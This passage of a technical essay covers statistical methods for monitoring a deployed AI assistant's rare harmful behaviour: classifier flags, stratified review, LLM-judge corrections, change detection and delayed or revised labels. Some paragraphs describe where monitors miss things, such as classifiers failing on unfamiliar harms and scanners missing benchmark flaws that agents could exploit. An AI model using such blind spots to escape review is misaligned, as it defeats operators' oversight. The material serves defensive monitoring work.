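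Kaur also compares the evidence from a clean test with the evidence from a single harmful answer. If a model's harm rate is either 1 in 1,000 or half that, a clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, while a run with exactly one harmful answer multiplies them by 1.54. When harm is common, the clean run is stronger evidence, but at 1 in 100,000, one harmful answer provides about 266 times as much information as a clean run, measured in bits. Similarly, for the assistant under random review, a harmful case roughly triples the odds that a shift has happened, while a clean day lowers them by 2%, so it takes about 55 clean days to offset one harmful case.

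### How many flags are true

A classifier makes review efficient by concentrating the harmful cases, but most of the tasks it flags may still be harmless. Before the shift, the weaker classifier flags an average of 0.8 harmful tasks and 10 harmless ones a day, so about 7% of its flags are correct. The stronger classifier wrongly flags 1 harmless task in 100,000. It flags an average of 0.8 harmful tasks and 1 harmless one a day, so about 44% of its flags are correct.

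The stronger classifier reduces the workload from about 11 reviews a day to about two, but it does not make the alarm any faster. Both classifiers catch the same harmful tasks, and only flags that reviewers confirm as harmful count towards the alarm. After the shift, the share of flags that are correct rises to 19% for the weaker classifier and 71% for the stronger one, although neither classifier has improved.

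Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, ran into the same arithmetic at Pinterest, where a language model labels content that may break the site's policies. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false. There is a standard correction. If the labeller catches a share s of true cases and wrongly marks a share f of the others, then

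true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

The formula works badly when f is much larger than the rate being estimated. The weaker classifier flags about 10.8 tasks in 100,000. With the correct f of 10 in 100,000, the formula returns the true rate of 1 in 100,000. If the operators believed f was 9 in 100,000, they would get about 2.25, and if they believed it was 11, they would get a negative number. People therefore need to check the flags, although the raw number of flags can still serve as an early signal.

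### What the classifier misses

If operators review only flagged tasks, they miss any harmful behaviour the classifier doesn't recognise. Suppose the harmful rate triples, but many of the new cases look different, so the classifier now catches 27% of harmful tasks instead of 80%. Reviewers would still confirm about 0.8 harmful flags a day, so waiting longer would not produce an alarm.

Mohl and colleagues measured how much automatic scanners can miss. They had two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search agents' records on benchmark tasks for four kinds of flaw, such as answers left where the agent could find them. GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, but only 25% of those with an unclear answer format. Sonnet 4.6 caught 17% of the cases in which broken tools had spoiled the test. Counting a record as flagged if either model flagged it raised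 the share caught to between 61% and 93%, but also produced more false flags. These estimates are rough (the 17% could be anything from 0 to 46%), and the human reviewers could see the scanners' output while they graded, which may have made them agree with the scanners more often.

Operators therefore still need to review some unflagged tasks at random. In the running example, the classifier misses one harmful task every five days before the shift. If people review 1,000 of the unflagged tasks each day, about 1%, they will find a missed case once in 500 days on average. Now suppose a new harmful behaviour appears twice a day and the classifier never flags it. The random review would find a first case after about 45 days on average, which is slow, but reviewing only flagged tasks would never reveal the change. Because the random review so rarely finds a case when nothing has changed, operators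 could treat the first one as an alarm and still have less than one false alarm a year from this source.

### Sampling by risk and weighting the results

Reviewing every flagged task and a small share of the rest is a form of *stratified sampling*. The operators divide the tasks into groups and review a different share of each. To estimate the overall rate, they weight each reviewed task by one divided by its chance of being reviewed. A flagged task, which is always reviewed, counts as one task, and an unflagged task with a 1% chance of review counts as 100.

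The weights remove the bias but can add a lot of noise. Over 100 days before the shift, reviewers would confirm about 80 harmful flagged tasks, while another 20 harmful tasks would go unflagged. The random review would probably find none of those 20, leaving the estimate at 80. If it found one, the estimate would jump to 180. The estimate would still average the correct figure of 100. Because of this noise, monitoring flagged and unflagged tasks separately is better for raising alarms than monitoring the weighted total.

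Mohl and colleagues used the same weighting. For each benchmark, they aimed to check 25 records that the scanners had flagged and 25 that they had not. They calculated that about 100 confirmed violations would let them measure a scanner's 85% catch rate to within 8.5 percentage points. Even with half the sample drawn from flagged records, they had trouble finding 100 violations. With random review, they would have had to check about 1,000 records to find 100 with a flaw present in 10% of them. Finding 100 cases of the assistant's harmful behaviour this way would take 10 million tasks, or 27 years at 1,000 a day.

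Pinterest's system gives each item its own chance of selection instead of dividing items into two groups. In each day's sample, that chance rises with the item's number of views and with a risk score from an existing safety model. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance above zero, even if the model rates it as harmless. Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as when they sampled by views alone.

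In simulations from the same study, sampling in proportion to the risk score made the uncertainty range 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the range almost three times as wide as simple proportion did, because a few low-risk items then carried very large weights. With a risk score that was much worse at telling violations from ordinary content, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the uncertainty range grew by 63%. A failing classifier therefore makes this kind of monitor slower and less precise, whereas a monitor that uses only flagged cases can go wrong without any visible sign.

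### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

In *Prediction-powered inference*, a judge grades a large number of outputs, and people and the judge both grade a small random sample. The sample shows how far the judge's average is from people's, and the monitor subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the large set. If the judge finds errors in 12% of 1,500 answers, and on 100 further answers the judge finds errors in 13% and people find them in 10%, the corrected error rate is 12 − (13 − 10) = 9%.

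In general, with N answers graded only by the judge and n graded by both, the estimate is

η × (judge's average on the N) + (people's average on the n) − η × (judge's average on the n).

η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge, and at η = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. As long as both sets are random samples of the same stream, the judge's errors cancel on average for any η, however bad the judge is. Relying on the judge makes the estimate less noisy if the judge is good, but can make it noisier if the judge is bad.

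*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, from February 2026, builds this estimate into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful changes. The combined method still limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, without assuming anything about the judge's accuracy, provided that at least one true label arrives at every step. In the experiments, each step brought one answer with a true label and 15 with only machine labels. The experiments allowed a lenient 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have lengthened the delays.

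In the language-model experiment, a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions from established benchmarks. From step 200 on, these included some questions it could not answer. Its average error since the start passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the same test using only true labels raised one at about step 530. In an experiment with increasingly noisy images, the error passed the tolerated level at step 600, and the two alarms came at about steps 760 and 800, respectively.

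The delay between the error passing the limit and the alarm fell by only about 12% for the language model and 20% for the images. In the language-model case, about 7,500 machine labels saved about 30 true ones, which may still be worthwhile if a machine label costs a fraction of a penny and an expert's costs several pounds. Better judges helped more. The alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and at about step 509 with the weakest of the five judges. No judge can remove the part of the delay caused by the 200 good steps in the average, which is most of it.

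According to the paper's appendix, machine labels speed up the alarm only if they reduce the noise by enough to make up for looser bounds in the test. The bounds are looser because each step's estimate subtracts one set of grades from another, so it can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and the test has to allow for this wider range.

For rare behaviours the noise reduction can be tiny. With the best choice of η and far more machine labels than human ones, the variance of the estimate falls by roughly

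(share of harmful cases caught) × (share of flags that are true).

That is 0.8 × 0.074, or 6%, for the weaker classifier in the running example, and 0.8 × 0.44, or about 36%, for the stronger one. Relying fully on the weaker classifier (η = 1) would make the variance about ten times as large as with human labels alone, because its false flags outnumber the harmful tasks ten to one. The human labels in this method come from a random sample, which hardly ever includes a harmful task, so sending the reviewers to the flagged tasks helps far more.

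### Choosing what to review next

The designs so far fix the amount of review in advance, but a monitor can also review little while everything looks normal and more as evidence of a shift grows. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) presents a version of CUSUM that skips observations when the evidence suggests there has been no shift. It did much better than skipping the same number at random. For normally distributed data and moderate false-alarm limits, Xie and colleagues report that the Bayesian counterpart more than halves the number of observations taken before the change, with a detection delay within 10% of the original rule's.

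Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, use a cheaper test instead of skipping observations. For an AI assistant, the expensive test might be a human review and the cheap one a judge's score. The monitor starts with the expensive test and adds up the evidence as CUSUM does. It switches to the cheap test when the sum falls below zero, and returns to the expensive one when the sum climbs back to zero or after a set number of cheap observations. Lubenia and Banerjee prove that operators can limit the expensive test to any chosen share of the time before a change. The detection delay is then at most a fixed amount longer than with constant expensive testing, however high the alarm threshold.

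The proof assumes that the change also affects the cheap test's results. If a judge cannot recognise a new kind of harm, its scores will keep the sum low, and human review will resume only when the limit on consecutive cheap observations is reached. Operators who expect unfamiliar failures should set that limit low.

Choosing where to look matters as much as choosing when. Beytur (2026), in *Offloading and Managing Change in Cloud-Assisted Machine Learning Systems*, a doctoral dissertation, studies many devices that each run a small model, with a larger model on a server that can check one device's answer at a time. The aim is to raise an alarm once more than a tolerated share of the devices has lost a certain amount of accuracy. Beytur compares two strategies:

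- The targeted strategy keeps a separate CUSUM for each device. If the operators tolerate K bad devices, it always checks the one with the (K + 1)-th highest sum, because that device is the closest to tipping the balance.
- The pooled strategy checks devices at random and keeps one sum for all of them.

Let N be the number of devices, ρ* the tolerated share, ρ the share actually affected, p the normal accuracy, Δ the loss of accuracy and γ the required run length. If all devices are alike, the delays are roughly

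targeted: N ρ* × 2p(1 − p) ln γ / Δ²,

pooled: 2p(1 − p) ln γ / [(ρ − ρ*)² Δ²].

The targeted strategy is faster when N ρ* is less than 1/(ρ − ρ*)². With 50 devices and a tolerated share of 10%, N ρ* is 5. If 20% of the devices are affected, 1/(ρ − ρ*)² is 100 and targeting should be much faster, as it was in Beytur's simulations. If half are affected, it is 6.25, so the two strategies should be nearly equal, and pooling was faster in the simulations. The delay of the targeted strategy also grew in proportion to the number of devices, because it has to gather evidence on each one separately, while the delay of the pooled strategy hardly changed.

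Targeting did worse when the damage spread slowly. In a simulation of 100 cameras whose lenses gradually became dirty, targeting took longer to detect the change when half of the cameras were eventually affected than when 15% were. Widespread damage passed the tolerated 10% early, when many of the affected cameras had barely started to fail, so each gave only weak evidence. For an operator whose assistant serves many customers, a fault confined to a few of them similarly calls for close attention to the most suspicious accounts, while a small decline everywhere calls for a random sample across all accounts.

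### When the chosen labels are slow

Beytur's targeted strategy needs the result of each check before it can choose the next. The server's model supplies that result at once, but human experts take longer. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, studied a system that selects the most informative cases for an expert to label while earlier requests are still pending. Such a system tends to use more of its labelling budget on near-copies of the same case, because its uncertainty about that type of case stays the same until the first label arrives.

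One remedy is to fill in each pending label with a guess based on the three most similar labelled cases, giving more weight to recent ones. The system then treats that case as provisionally labelled and turns to other cases. Across several artificial and real data streams, this produced more accurate models than the best earlier method, even when that method was given the average delay in advance.

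Slow labels harm the detection of change more than they harm the choice of which cases to label. Castellani and colleagues ran two standard detectors, one of them ADWIN, on the model's error rate, measured on the cases whose labels were requested. When labels were few or late, the detectors either missed the change or found it only after the model, which kept learning from new labels, had recovered. On one artificial stream, ADWIN did well only if the expert labelled more than a quarter of all cases and the labels arrived within about 200 cases. Labelling that share of the assistant's cases would take over 25,000 reviews a day.

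They therefore used a detector that looks only at the inputs and needs no labels. When it flagged a change, the system requested labels at four times the normal rate for about 143 cases, then at half the normal rate for about 857, which kept the total the same. This raised accuracy considerably. However, in most of their streams they had created the change by corrupting the inputs, which is the kind of change this detector can pick up. It would miss a change that left the inputs as they were, so the system would not request the extra labels.

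## What late labels do to a detector

In the running example, every label arrives exactly 14 days late, so CUSUM processes the same daily counts as before, two weeks later. False alarms stay as rare as they were, but the detection delay grows from 4.6 days to about 18.6. By then the assistant has carried out about 56 harmful tasks since the shift, although the alarm is based on only the first 14 of those tasks.

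A stricter threshold adds proportionally less to the detection delay when labels arrive late. Moving from one false alarm a year to one in ten years lengthened the delay by more than a third when labels arrived at once, but by only about a tenth with the lag, from 18.6 to 20.3 days. A better detector can save at most 4.6 of those 18.6 days, so operators who want faster alarms should look first at how long the investigations take.

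A fixed lag can also leave a dashboard empty. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria work out how many recent cases a monitor must cover if it is to contain at least one confirmed case of a rare kind. If a share p of cases is of that kind, reviewers request labels for a share b of all cases, and labels arrive after Δ further cases, then keeping the chance of an empty window below δ requires a window of

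W ≥ Δ + ln(1/δ) / [−ln(1 − pb)].

With full review and δ at 5%, the second term again follows the rule of three and comes to 300,000 tasks, or three days. The assistant's operators therefore need a window of 17 days. A dashboard covering only the past week would never contain a confirmed harmful task, however the assistant behaved.

Experiments support the view that label delay adds directly to detection delay. Gomes and colleagues generated a stream of 100,000 artificial cases with three abrupt changes. Their classifier, a group of ten models, replaced its members whenever ADWIN detected a rise in their errors. With immediate labels, most detections came right after each change. When labels arrived 10,000 cases late, the detections came about 10,000 cases later. The classifier also spent longer periods with an accuracy below 50%, which is worse than guessing because the two possible answers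 were equally common.

A shift that grows gradually will also be larger by the time of the alarm. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested a classifier that predicts whether people working in technology will seek treatment for a mental health condition. Over 20 steps of about 1.7 days each, the simulation halved the strength of the link between having a condition that interferes with work and seeking treatment. The alarm was set to go off if precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell by more than five percentage points.

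With immediate labels, the alarm came at step 6, when the link had weakened by 15%. With a lag of one week, or four steps, it came at step 10, when the link had weakened by 25%. Lags of a month and a year produced no alarm because the simulation stopped at step 20. Adding those lags to step 6 suggests the alarms would have come at about steps 24 and 225. The alarm at step 6 was partly luck, since precision recovered enough to cancel it for the next three steps.

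### Changes that are detectable before the labels

Zliobaite (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, analysed when a monitor can avoid this wait. The answer depends on whether the inputs change and whether the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes. Gomes and colleagues summarise the analysis in a table like this one:

| | The relation changes | The relation stays the same |
|---|---|---|
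| **The inputs change** | Important and observable | Observable |
| **The inputs stay the same** | Important but unobservable | No change |

"Important" here means that the right rule for making decisions has changed. This definition is narrow because a change in the inputs alone can also do harm, as with the mammography software update described earlier. "Observable" is limited too, because before labels arrive, a monitor can detect a change in the inputs but not whether their relation to the labels has also changed.

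Zliobaite proposed using standard statistical tests to compare a classifier's recent outputs with its earlier ones, looking at either its probabilities or its final decisions. *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) compared this approach and two other label-free methods with detectors that had labels, on 19 data streams. Each alarm triggered retraining on recent cases. On a credit-scoring stream, the classifier scored 0.24 when the detector received labels immediately and 0.14 when they arrived 500 cases late, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With each of the label-free methods it scored 0.10, the same as a model that was never retrained. A delay of 500 cases in a stream of 150,000 seems too short to explain the fall from 0.24 to 0.14, which may owe more to which cases the model was retrained on.

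Across all 19 streams, short delays alone did little harm. Among the ten methods compared, the detector with immediate labels ranked 4.3 on average for the accuracy of its retrained models. Its average rank was 4.5 with late labels and 4.3 with only half of the labels, but worsened to 6.0 when labels were both late and incomplete.

### When the lag varies

Real investigations take different lengths of time. Let F(a) be the share of harmful cases that investigators confirm within a days. If λ harmful cases happen each day, the expected number of confirmed cases from a day that is now a days old is

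λF(a).

Suppose the assistant's investigators still take 14 days on average to confirm a case, but the lag now follows an exponential distribution, F(a) = 1 − e^(−a/14). They then confirm some cases within a day and a few only after two months.

| Age of the day's tasks | Share of cases confirmed | Confirmed cases at the base rate | Confirmed cases after the tripling | Standard deviation of the corrected rate at the base rate |
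|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7% | 0.07 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| 3 days | 19% | 0.19 | 0.58 | 2.3 |
| 7 days | 39% | 0.39 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 14 days | 63% | 0.63 | 1.90 | 1.3 |
| 28 days | 86% | 0.86 | 2.59 | 1.1 |
| 56 days | 98% | 0.98 | 2.95 | 1.0 |

Without a correction, recent days look better than older ones. At the base rate, a chart of the past two weeks would show about 5.5 of the 14 cases that had occurred, an apparent fall of 60%. Even after the rate has tripled, the number of confirmed cases from a given day stays below the normal average of one until almost six days later.

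Dividing each count by F(a) removes this bias but makes the newest estimates very noisy. A single confirmed case among yesterday's tasks raises the estimate from zero to 14.5 cases a day. The last column is derived from the variance of the corrected rate, λ/F(a). Health agencies face the same problem with infection counts, because reports of the latest cases are still arriving, and epidemiologists call the correction *nowcasting*.

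A detector can avoid the division by comparing each count with λF(a) instead of λ. In the running example, the score for a day with x confirmed cases becomes

x ln 3 − 2F(a).

A recent day then carries little weight at first and gains more as its cases are confirmed. This takes more computation, because the scores of past days keep changing. CUSUM's simple daily update no longer works, so the monitor has to recalculate the sum for every possible starting day and take the largest. The betting argument behind e-detectors still holds, and the threshold of 5.90 still gives at least a year between false alarms on average, provided that F is right.

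To a first approximation, this detector catches the tripling in 13 days, compared with 18.6 days for a fixed lag of the same average length. It is faster because investigators confirm some cases early. Two simpler methods are slower. Operators who ignore each day's tasks until investigators have confirmed 95% of its cases would wait 42 days and then need almost five more to detect the change. Counting cases by confirmation date instead of task date would avoid the false improvement, but new cases would at first be mixed with many old ones, so the alarm would take about 20 days.

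### When reviewing speeds up or slows down

The correction depends on investigators working at the same speed as in the past. If their average lag fell from 14 days to 7 while the assistant behaved as usual, the number of confirmed cases from yesterday's tasks would almost double, and the number from week-old tasks would rise by 61%. A team that hires staff or clears a backlog can therefore produce what looks like a behavioural shift.

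Slower reviewing can hide a real shift. If the average lag for new tasks doubles to 28 days just as the rate of harmful behaviour triples, a detector that still corrects for lag with the old F would take about 36 days to raise the alarm, compared with 18 if the operators had updated F.

Updating F is hard because recent cases give a biased sample of lags. Any case from the past week that investigators have already confirmed has a lag of less than a week, so averaging the lags of recent confirmed cases underestimates how long confirmation takes. Operators can get a fair estimate from tasks old enough for nearly all their cases to have been confirmed, but that estimate describes how quickly the team worked a month or two ago. Verdicts on harmless flags can reveal a change in speed sooner, since the weaker classifier produces about ten of those flags a day. This works only if harmless cases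 take about as long to settle as harmful ones, which isn't true of the five-year diabetes forecast, for example.

### Labels that the model's decisions prevent

If a model rejects a loan applicant, there will never be a repayment record to check the decision against. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) note in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* that medical statisticians have long known a version of this problem as verification bias, where the result of a diagnostic test can determine whether a patient has the biopsy that would show if the test was right.

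The distortion can be large. Suppose a bank's model blocks 80 of 100 fraudulent payments, and the bank investigates only one in ten of the blocked payments. The bank will confirm 8 of the frauds the model caught and, once customers complain, all 20 it missed. The model's recall, the share of frauds it catches, will appear to be 8 out of 28, or 29%, when it is really 80%.

The weighting from stratified sampling corrects this by counting the 8 confirmed frauds as 80, which brings the estimate back to 80 out of 100. But if the bank investigates none of the blocked payments, it has nothing to weight and cannot tell whether the model is blocking more fraud or more honest customers.

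### Counting pending cases by their probability

Prati and de Faria propose a correction for both late and missing labels. It works in three steps:

1. When a case arrives, the monitor converts the model's score into a probability, using a calibration that it has fitted to the labels received so far.
2. It counts the case in fractions. A flagged payment with a 30% probability of fraud adds 0.3 to the frauds caught and 0.7 to the false flags.
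3. If the label arrives, the monitor removes those fractions and counts the case in full. If no label ever arrives, the fractions stay.

The remaining error depends on how well the probabilities match actual outcomes in the unlabelled cases. The model's raw scores can be very poor substitutes for these probabilities. Prati and de Faria tested them on a stream of 284,807 card payments in which labels for flagged payments were mostly missing. The estimated F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.95 when the true value was 0.01, because the raw scores agreed with the model's own decision to flag.

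Calibration helped a lot. The next table gives the average error in measured recall, in percentage points, for the card payments and for a set of network connections that includes attacks. The payments, connections and true labels were real, but Prati and de Faria simulated the delays and hid all but 10% of the labels for flagged cases.

| Data and average lag | No correction | Weighting by the chance of a label | Counting by probability |
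|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments, no lag | −43 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Card payments, 300 cases | −42 | −0.4 | −14 |
| Network connections, no lag | −24 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Network connections, 300 cases | −25 | 0 | −0.4 |

The correction removed only part of the error for card payments with late labels, and it made some other estimates less accurate. On the network data, the uncorrected precision estimate was almost exactly right, while the corrected one was 9 points too low. Prati and de Faria examined one run more closely. Among its flagged connections without labels, the calibrated probability of an attack averaged 86%, but 96% were attacks.

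Delays that depend on the verdict also skew the calibration, because it uses too many cases of the kind that investigators settle first. In simulations where positive cases took about 60 steps to confirm and negative ones about 5, the correction reduced the error in recall from 44 points to 9 when many labels were also missing. When every label eventually arrived, recall was nearly right without the correction, which added an error of 5.5 points.

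Weighting looks better in the table, but the weights there were based on the exact chance that each case would be labelled. In a simulation where that chance depended on the true verdict and the weights ignored this, the recall estimate was 23 points too high. Weighting also needs enough cases. When the monitor gave so much more weight to recent card payments that it was in effect using fewer than two frauds, the weighted estimate of recall was 29 points too low on average and varied greatly between runs.

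Counting unlabelled tasks by their estimated probability of harm works poorly for the assistant because harm is so rare. With a 14-day lag, 1.4 million tasks are always awaiting labels, and about 14 of them are harmful at the base rate. If the calibrated probabilities were too high by just 2 in 100,000 on average, the monitor would count 42 harmful tasks, the same number it would expect after a tripling. If the rate really did triple, the calibration would still be based on labels from before the shift, so the monitor would tend to count pending tasks at the old rate, which would weaken the evidence of the change.

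One of the method's successes has the same weakness. In a simulation with an average lag of 150 cases and a window of only 100, the corrected recall was within one point of the truth on average. Every case left the window before its label arrived, so the estimate consisted entirely of calibrated predictions, and there were no labels in the window to check whether those predictions were still right.

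### Outcomes changed by acting on the prediction

Even a timely, correct label can mislead the monitor if someone acted on the prediction. Feng and colleagues consider a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians can respond to a high predicted risk by scheduling a follow-up appointment five days after discharge, and if the appointment prevents the return, the prediction looks wrong.

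Suppose each patient in a group has a 40% risk of returning, which the appointment would cut to 20%. If half of them get the appointment, 30% return. If clinicians come to trust the model and book appointments for all of them, 20% return. The model's measured precision has dropped by a third, although its estimate of each patient's risk without the appointment is as good as before.

Feng and colleagues simulated twelve versions of a sudden change in patients' risks. They varied the size of the change, the group of patients affected, and whether the change applied to patients with or without the appointment. A monitor that ignored the clinicians' actions was the fastest to detect the change when risks changed for everybody, but only because measured precision had already dropped when the model went into use. In some other versions it was among the slowest.

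One remedy is to assign appointments partly at random, with known probabilities that still favour the recommended option, and to weight the outcomes to account for those probabilities. Clinicians would otherwise have given few patients appointments. Randomising sped up detection if the change affected patients with appointments, but slowed it if the change affected patients without them.

Without randomisation, the monitor must estimate how likely each patient was to get an appointment. This requires a period of observation before monitoring starts, and the estimate is valid only if the records contain everything that influenced both the clinicians' choices and the outcomes. The estimate also becomes less reliable as clinicians follow the model more closely, because fewer high-risk patients go without an appointment and can serve as a comparison.

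The most powerful of the adjusted methods tested whether the model's predicted risks were more extreme than the actual risks in any group of patients, given the care they received. It needs no weights and worked about as well on ordinary records as on randomised data. But it relies on complete records, and it can raise an alarm over a small group for which the model was poorly calibrated from the start.

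### From the alarm to the repair

Harm continues after an alarm until the repair is in place. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied a system that accepts or refuses transactions at the bank BGL BNP Paribas. Labels there typically take 10 days to arrive, and checking and deploying a retrained model takes another 28, so a new model enters service trained without labels from the last 38 days. If the assistant's operators also needed 28 days for a repair, the tripled rate would last 46.6 days and cause about 140 harmful tasks, roughly 93 more than normal.

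The team replayed about 1.1 million transactions from 5.6 years, using a stand-in for the bank's confidential model. They compared retraining at fixed intervals with retraining after alarms from a range of drift detectors. Tests that ignored the two delays overstated the benefit of the detectors by up to 40%. A version of the Page-Hinkley test, which is closely related to CUSUM, led to the most accurate decisions when the delays were ignored, but HDDM-W, which gives more weight to recent errors, did best when they were included. HDDM-W also beat the best fixed schedule, with 32 retrainings compared with the schedule's 136.

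Simonetto and colleagues halved and doubled the deployment delay without changing the detectors' settings. Results improved when the delay was halved and worsened when it was doubled. Most settings that had offered the best balance between accuracy and the number of retrainings no longer did so when the delay was halved.

On a smaller dataset of Australian electricity prices, with a total delay of 38 days, no retraining schedule did better than keeping the original model. Cutting the total to 10 days, one for labels and nine for deployment, made retraining after alarms worthwhile again.

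## Labels that are revised after they are recorded

The assistant's investigators have so far never changed a verdict, but real investigators do. Some first labels are only assumptions. If nobody complains about a task, the operators may record it as harmless, and a later complaint then adds a harmful case to a day that seemed to have none. Other revisions remove cases, as when a bank confirms a payment as fraud and the cardholder who reported it then remembers making it. Labels can also change because the definition changes, even if the facts of the case don't, as when a guideline committee lowers the diagnostic threshold for diabetes. A new definition can add or remove cases, and it affects many of them on the same date.

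### How long to wait before recording a negative

A harmful task may lead to a complaint, but no event confirms that a task was harmless. Operators who need negative labels therefore choose a *waiting window* of W days and label a task negative if no evidence of harm has appeared by the end of it. This label is a provisional negative, because evidence may still appear after the window ends.

In software-defect prediction, a well-studied case, a model predicts whether a code change will introduce a defect at the time a developer submits it. Developers learn the answer only when they find a defect and trace it back to the change that caused it. *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, by Cabral, Minku and colleagues, reports that this lag ranged from 1 day to 4,210 days (about eleven and a half years) in ten open-source projects. The table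 shows four of them.

| Project | A quarter of defects found within | Half within | Three quarters within | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 2 days | 15 days | 140 days | 2,078 days |
| Nova | 20 days | 97 days | 268 days | 2,355 days |
| Tomcat | 11 days | 201 days | 871 days | 4,210 days |
| Spring-Integration | 75 days | 417 days | 1,030 days | 3,542 days |

The true lags are longer, since the data include only defects that developers had found by the time the records ended.

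Cabral and colleagues proposed waiting 90 days before labelling a change clean. If a defect is found later, they correct the label and present the change to the model again. They argue that the median lag was below or close to 90 days in eight of the ten projects, and that earlier research had advised against training on changes more than 90 days old. But the median was above 90 days in six projects. More than half of the faulty changes in those six would first be labelled clean, as would almost three quarters of those in Spring-Integration.

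Some of these labels may never be corrected. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022) cites a finding that developers released over 65% of vulnerability patches silently. It concludes that most errors in security labels are on code recorded as clean.

A longer window makes labels more accurate but older. In *A Procedure to Continuously Evaluate Predictive Performance of Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Song and Minku tested whether inaccuracy or age matters more when monitoring a defect predictor. They compared windows of 15, 30, 60 and 90 days on 13 projects. To approximate ground truth, they dropped the newest changes from each project, so that every remaining clean label had stood for longer than 99% of that project's known lags.

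Lengthening the window from 15 to 90 days cut the share of faulty changes wrongly recorded as clean by 26% in the median project, but it usually made the estimates of the predictor's performance less accurate. In the median project, their error grew by about 3.7 percentage points, and in VSCode the choice of window made a difference of about 25 points. Wrong labels alone accounted for at most about 3 points, so Song and Minku attribute the rest to stale data. For monitoring, a shorter window was usually better than the 90 days proposed for training, although four projects sometimes did better with a longer one.

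This result probably does not apply to rare harms. Song and Minku's performance measure combines the share of faulty changes that the model catches with the share of clean changes that it passes. These shares change little if some faulty changes are not recorded as faulty and the rest are typical. Song and Minku also averaged the measure over each project's whole history, so an estimate that was too high in one year could offset one that was too low in another. A count of harmful tasks, by contrast, falls by one for every case wrongly recorded as harmless.

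### Delayed purchases in advertising

Advertising companies predict whether a click on an advertisement will lead to a purchase. *Real Negatives Matter* (2021) distinguishes two periods after the click. The attribution window is the time during which a purchase still counts as a result of the click. The waiting window, which can be much shorter, is the time before the click enters the training data. If the purchase happens after the waiting window but within the attribution window, the click has already been recorded as not leading to a purchase, which is called a "fake negative". The label is final once the attribution window closes because the parties have agreed on that cutoff, whereas the operators of an AI assistant have no such agreement with the people it might harm.

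*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains that a longer wait improves the labels but makes the data less fresh. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes a method by Ktena and colleagues that avoids the wait by recording every case as negative at once and adding a second, positive copy if a conversion follows. With 100 clicks and 10 conversions, the data contain 110 records, of which 10 are positive. The apparent conversion rate is b = 10/110, or 9.1%, and b / (1 − b) recovers the true 10%.

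For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, the extra copies barely affect the rate. But the positive copies for recent tasks have not arrived yet, so the rate needs the correction for unconfirmed cases described in the previous section.

Fake negatives are also harder to predict than the average case. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) divided the conversions in a test set into five equal groups by delay. Even a model trained on the true labels did somewhat worse on the slower conversions, and the ordinary model, trained on provisional labels, fell further behind it as the delay grew. A monitor with a short window may therefore leave out the cases the model handles worst and make the model look better than it is.

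### First labels against a settled baseline

Operators usually estimate the base rate from old records, whose labels have had time to be corrected, and then run the monitor on this week's verdicts. If investigators often overturn their first verdicts, the base rate and the new verdicts are not comparable.

Suppose a fifth of the assistant's confirmed cases are later overturned. The settled records contain one harmful task a day, so there must be 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 initial confirmations a day. CUSUM therefore receives 25% more cases than its baseline of one a day, even though the assistant has not changed.

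The effect on false alarms is much larger than 25%. In the betting version of CUSUM, a day with x cases multiplies the gambler's money by 3ˣe⁻². At a rate of μ cases a day, this multiplier averages e^(2μ − 2). The average is 1 at the base rate of one case a day, so the bet is fair. At 1.25 cases a day, it rises to e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the gambler can expect a profit of about 65% a day.

To find the new guarantee, we need a power θ of the multiplier that again averages 1. For Poisson counts this means

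1.25 (3^θ − 1) = 2θ,

which gives θ = 0.646. As a check, 3^0.646 is 2.033, so both sides equal 1.29. The alarm sounds when the fortune reaches £365, and the fortune raised to the power θ is then

365^0.646 ≈ 45.

The guaranteed time between false alarms has fallen from at least 365 days to at least 45. If investigators overturned only a tenth of their confirmations, the guarantee would be about 138 days.

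The 45 days and the 365 days are both lower bounds, so alarms would be less frequent than these figures suggest. If the operators tuned the threshold so that the true average at the base rate was exactly one false alarm a year, the overcounting would produce one about every 94 days, which is still about four times as many as they had planned for.

Provisional negatives cause the opposite error. If investigation times vary as in the previous section and the operators record every unconfirmed task as harmless after 14 days, the stream contains 0.63 cases a day before the tripling and 1.90 after it. The average CUSUM score after the tripling is less than +0.1, compared with +1.30 when every case is counted, so the sum has almost no upward trend and a real tripling could go unnoticed for weeks.

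Overturned labels also affect where operators look for problems. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) reports a study by Herzig and colleagues of misclassified software issue reports, such as defects filed as improvement requests. Correcting the types replaced 16% to 40% of the files in the tenth with the most defects.

### Comparing labels of the same age

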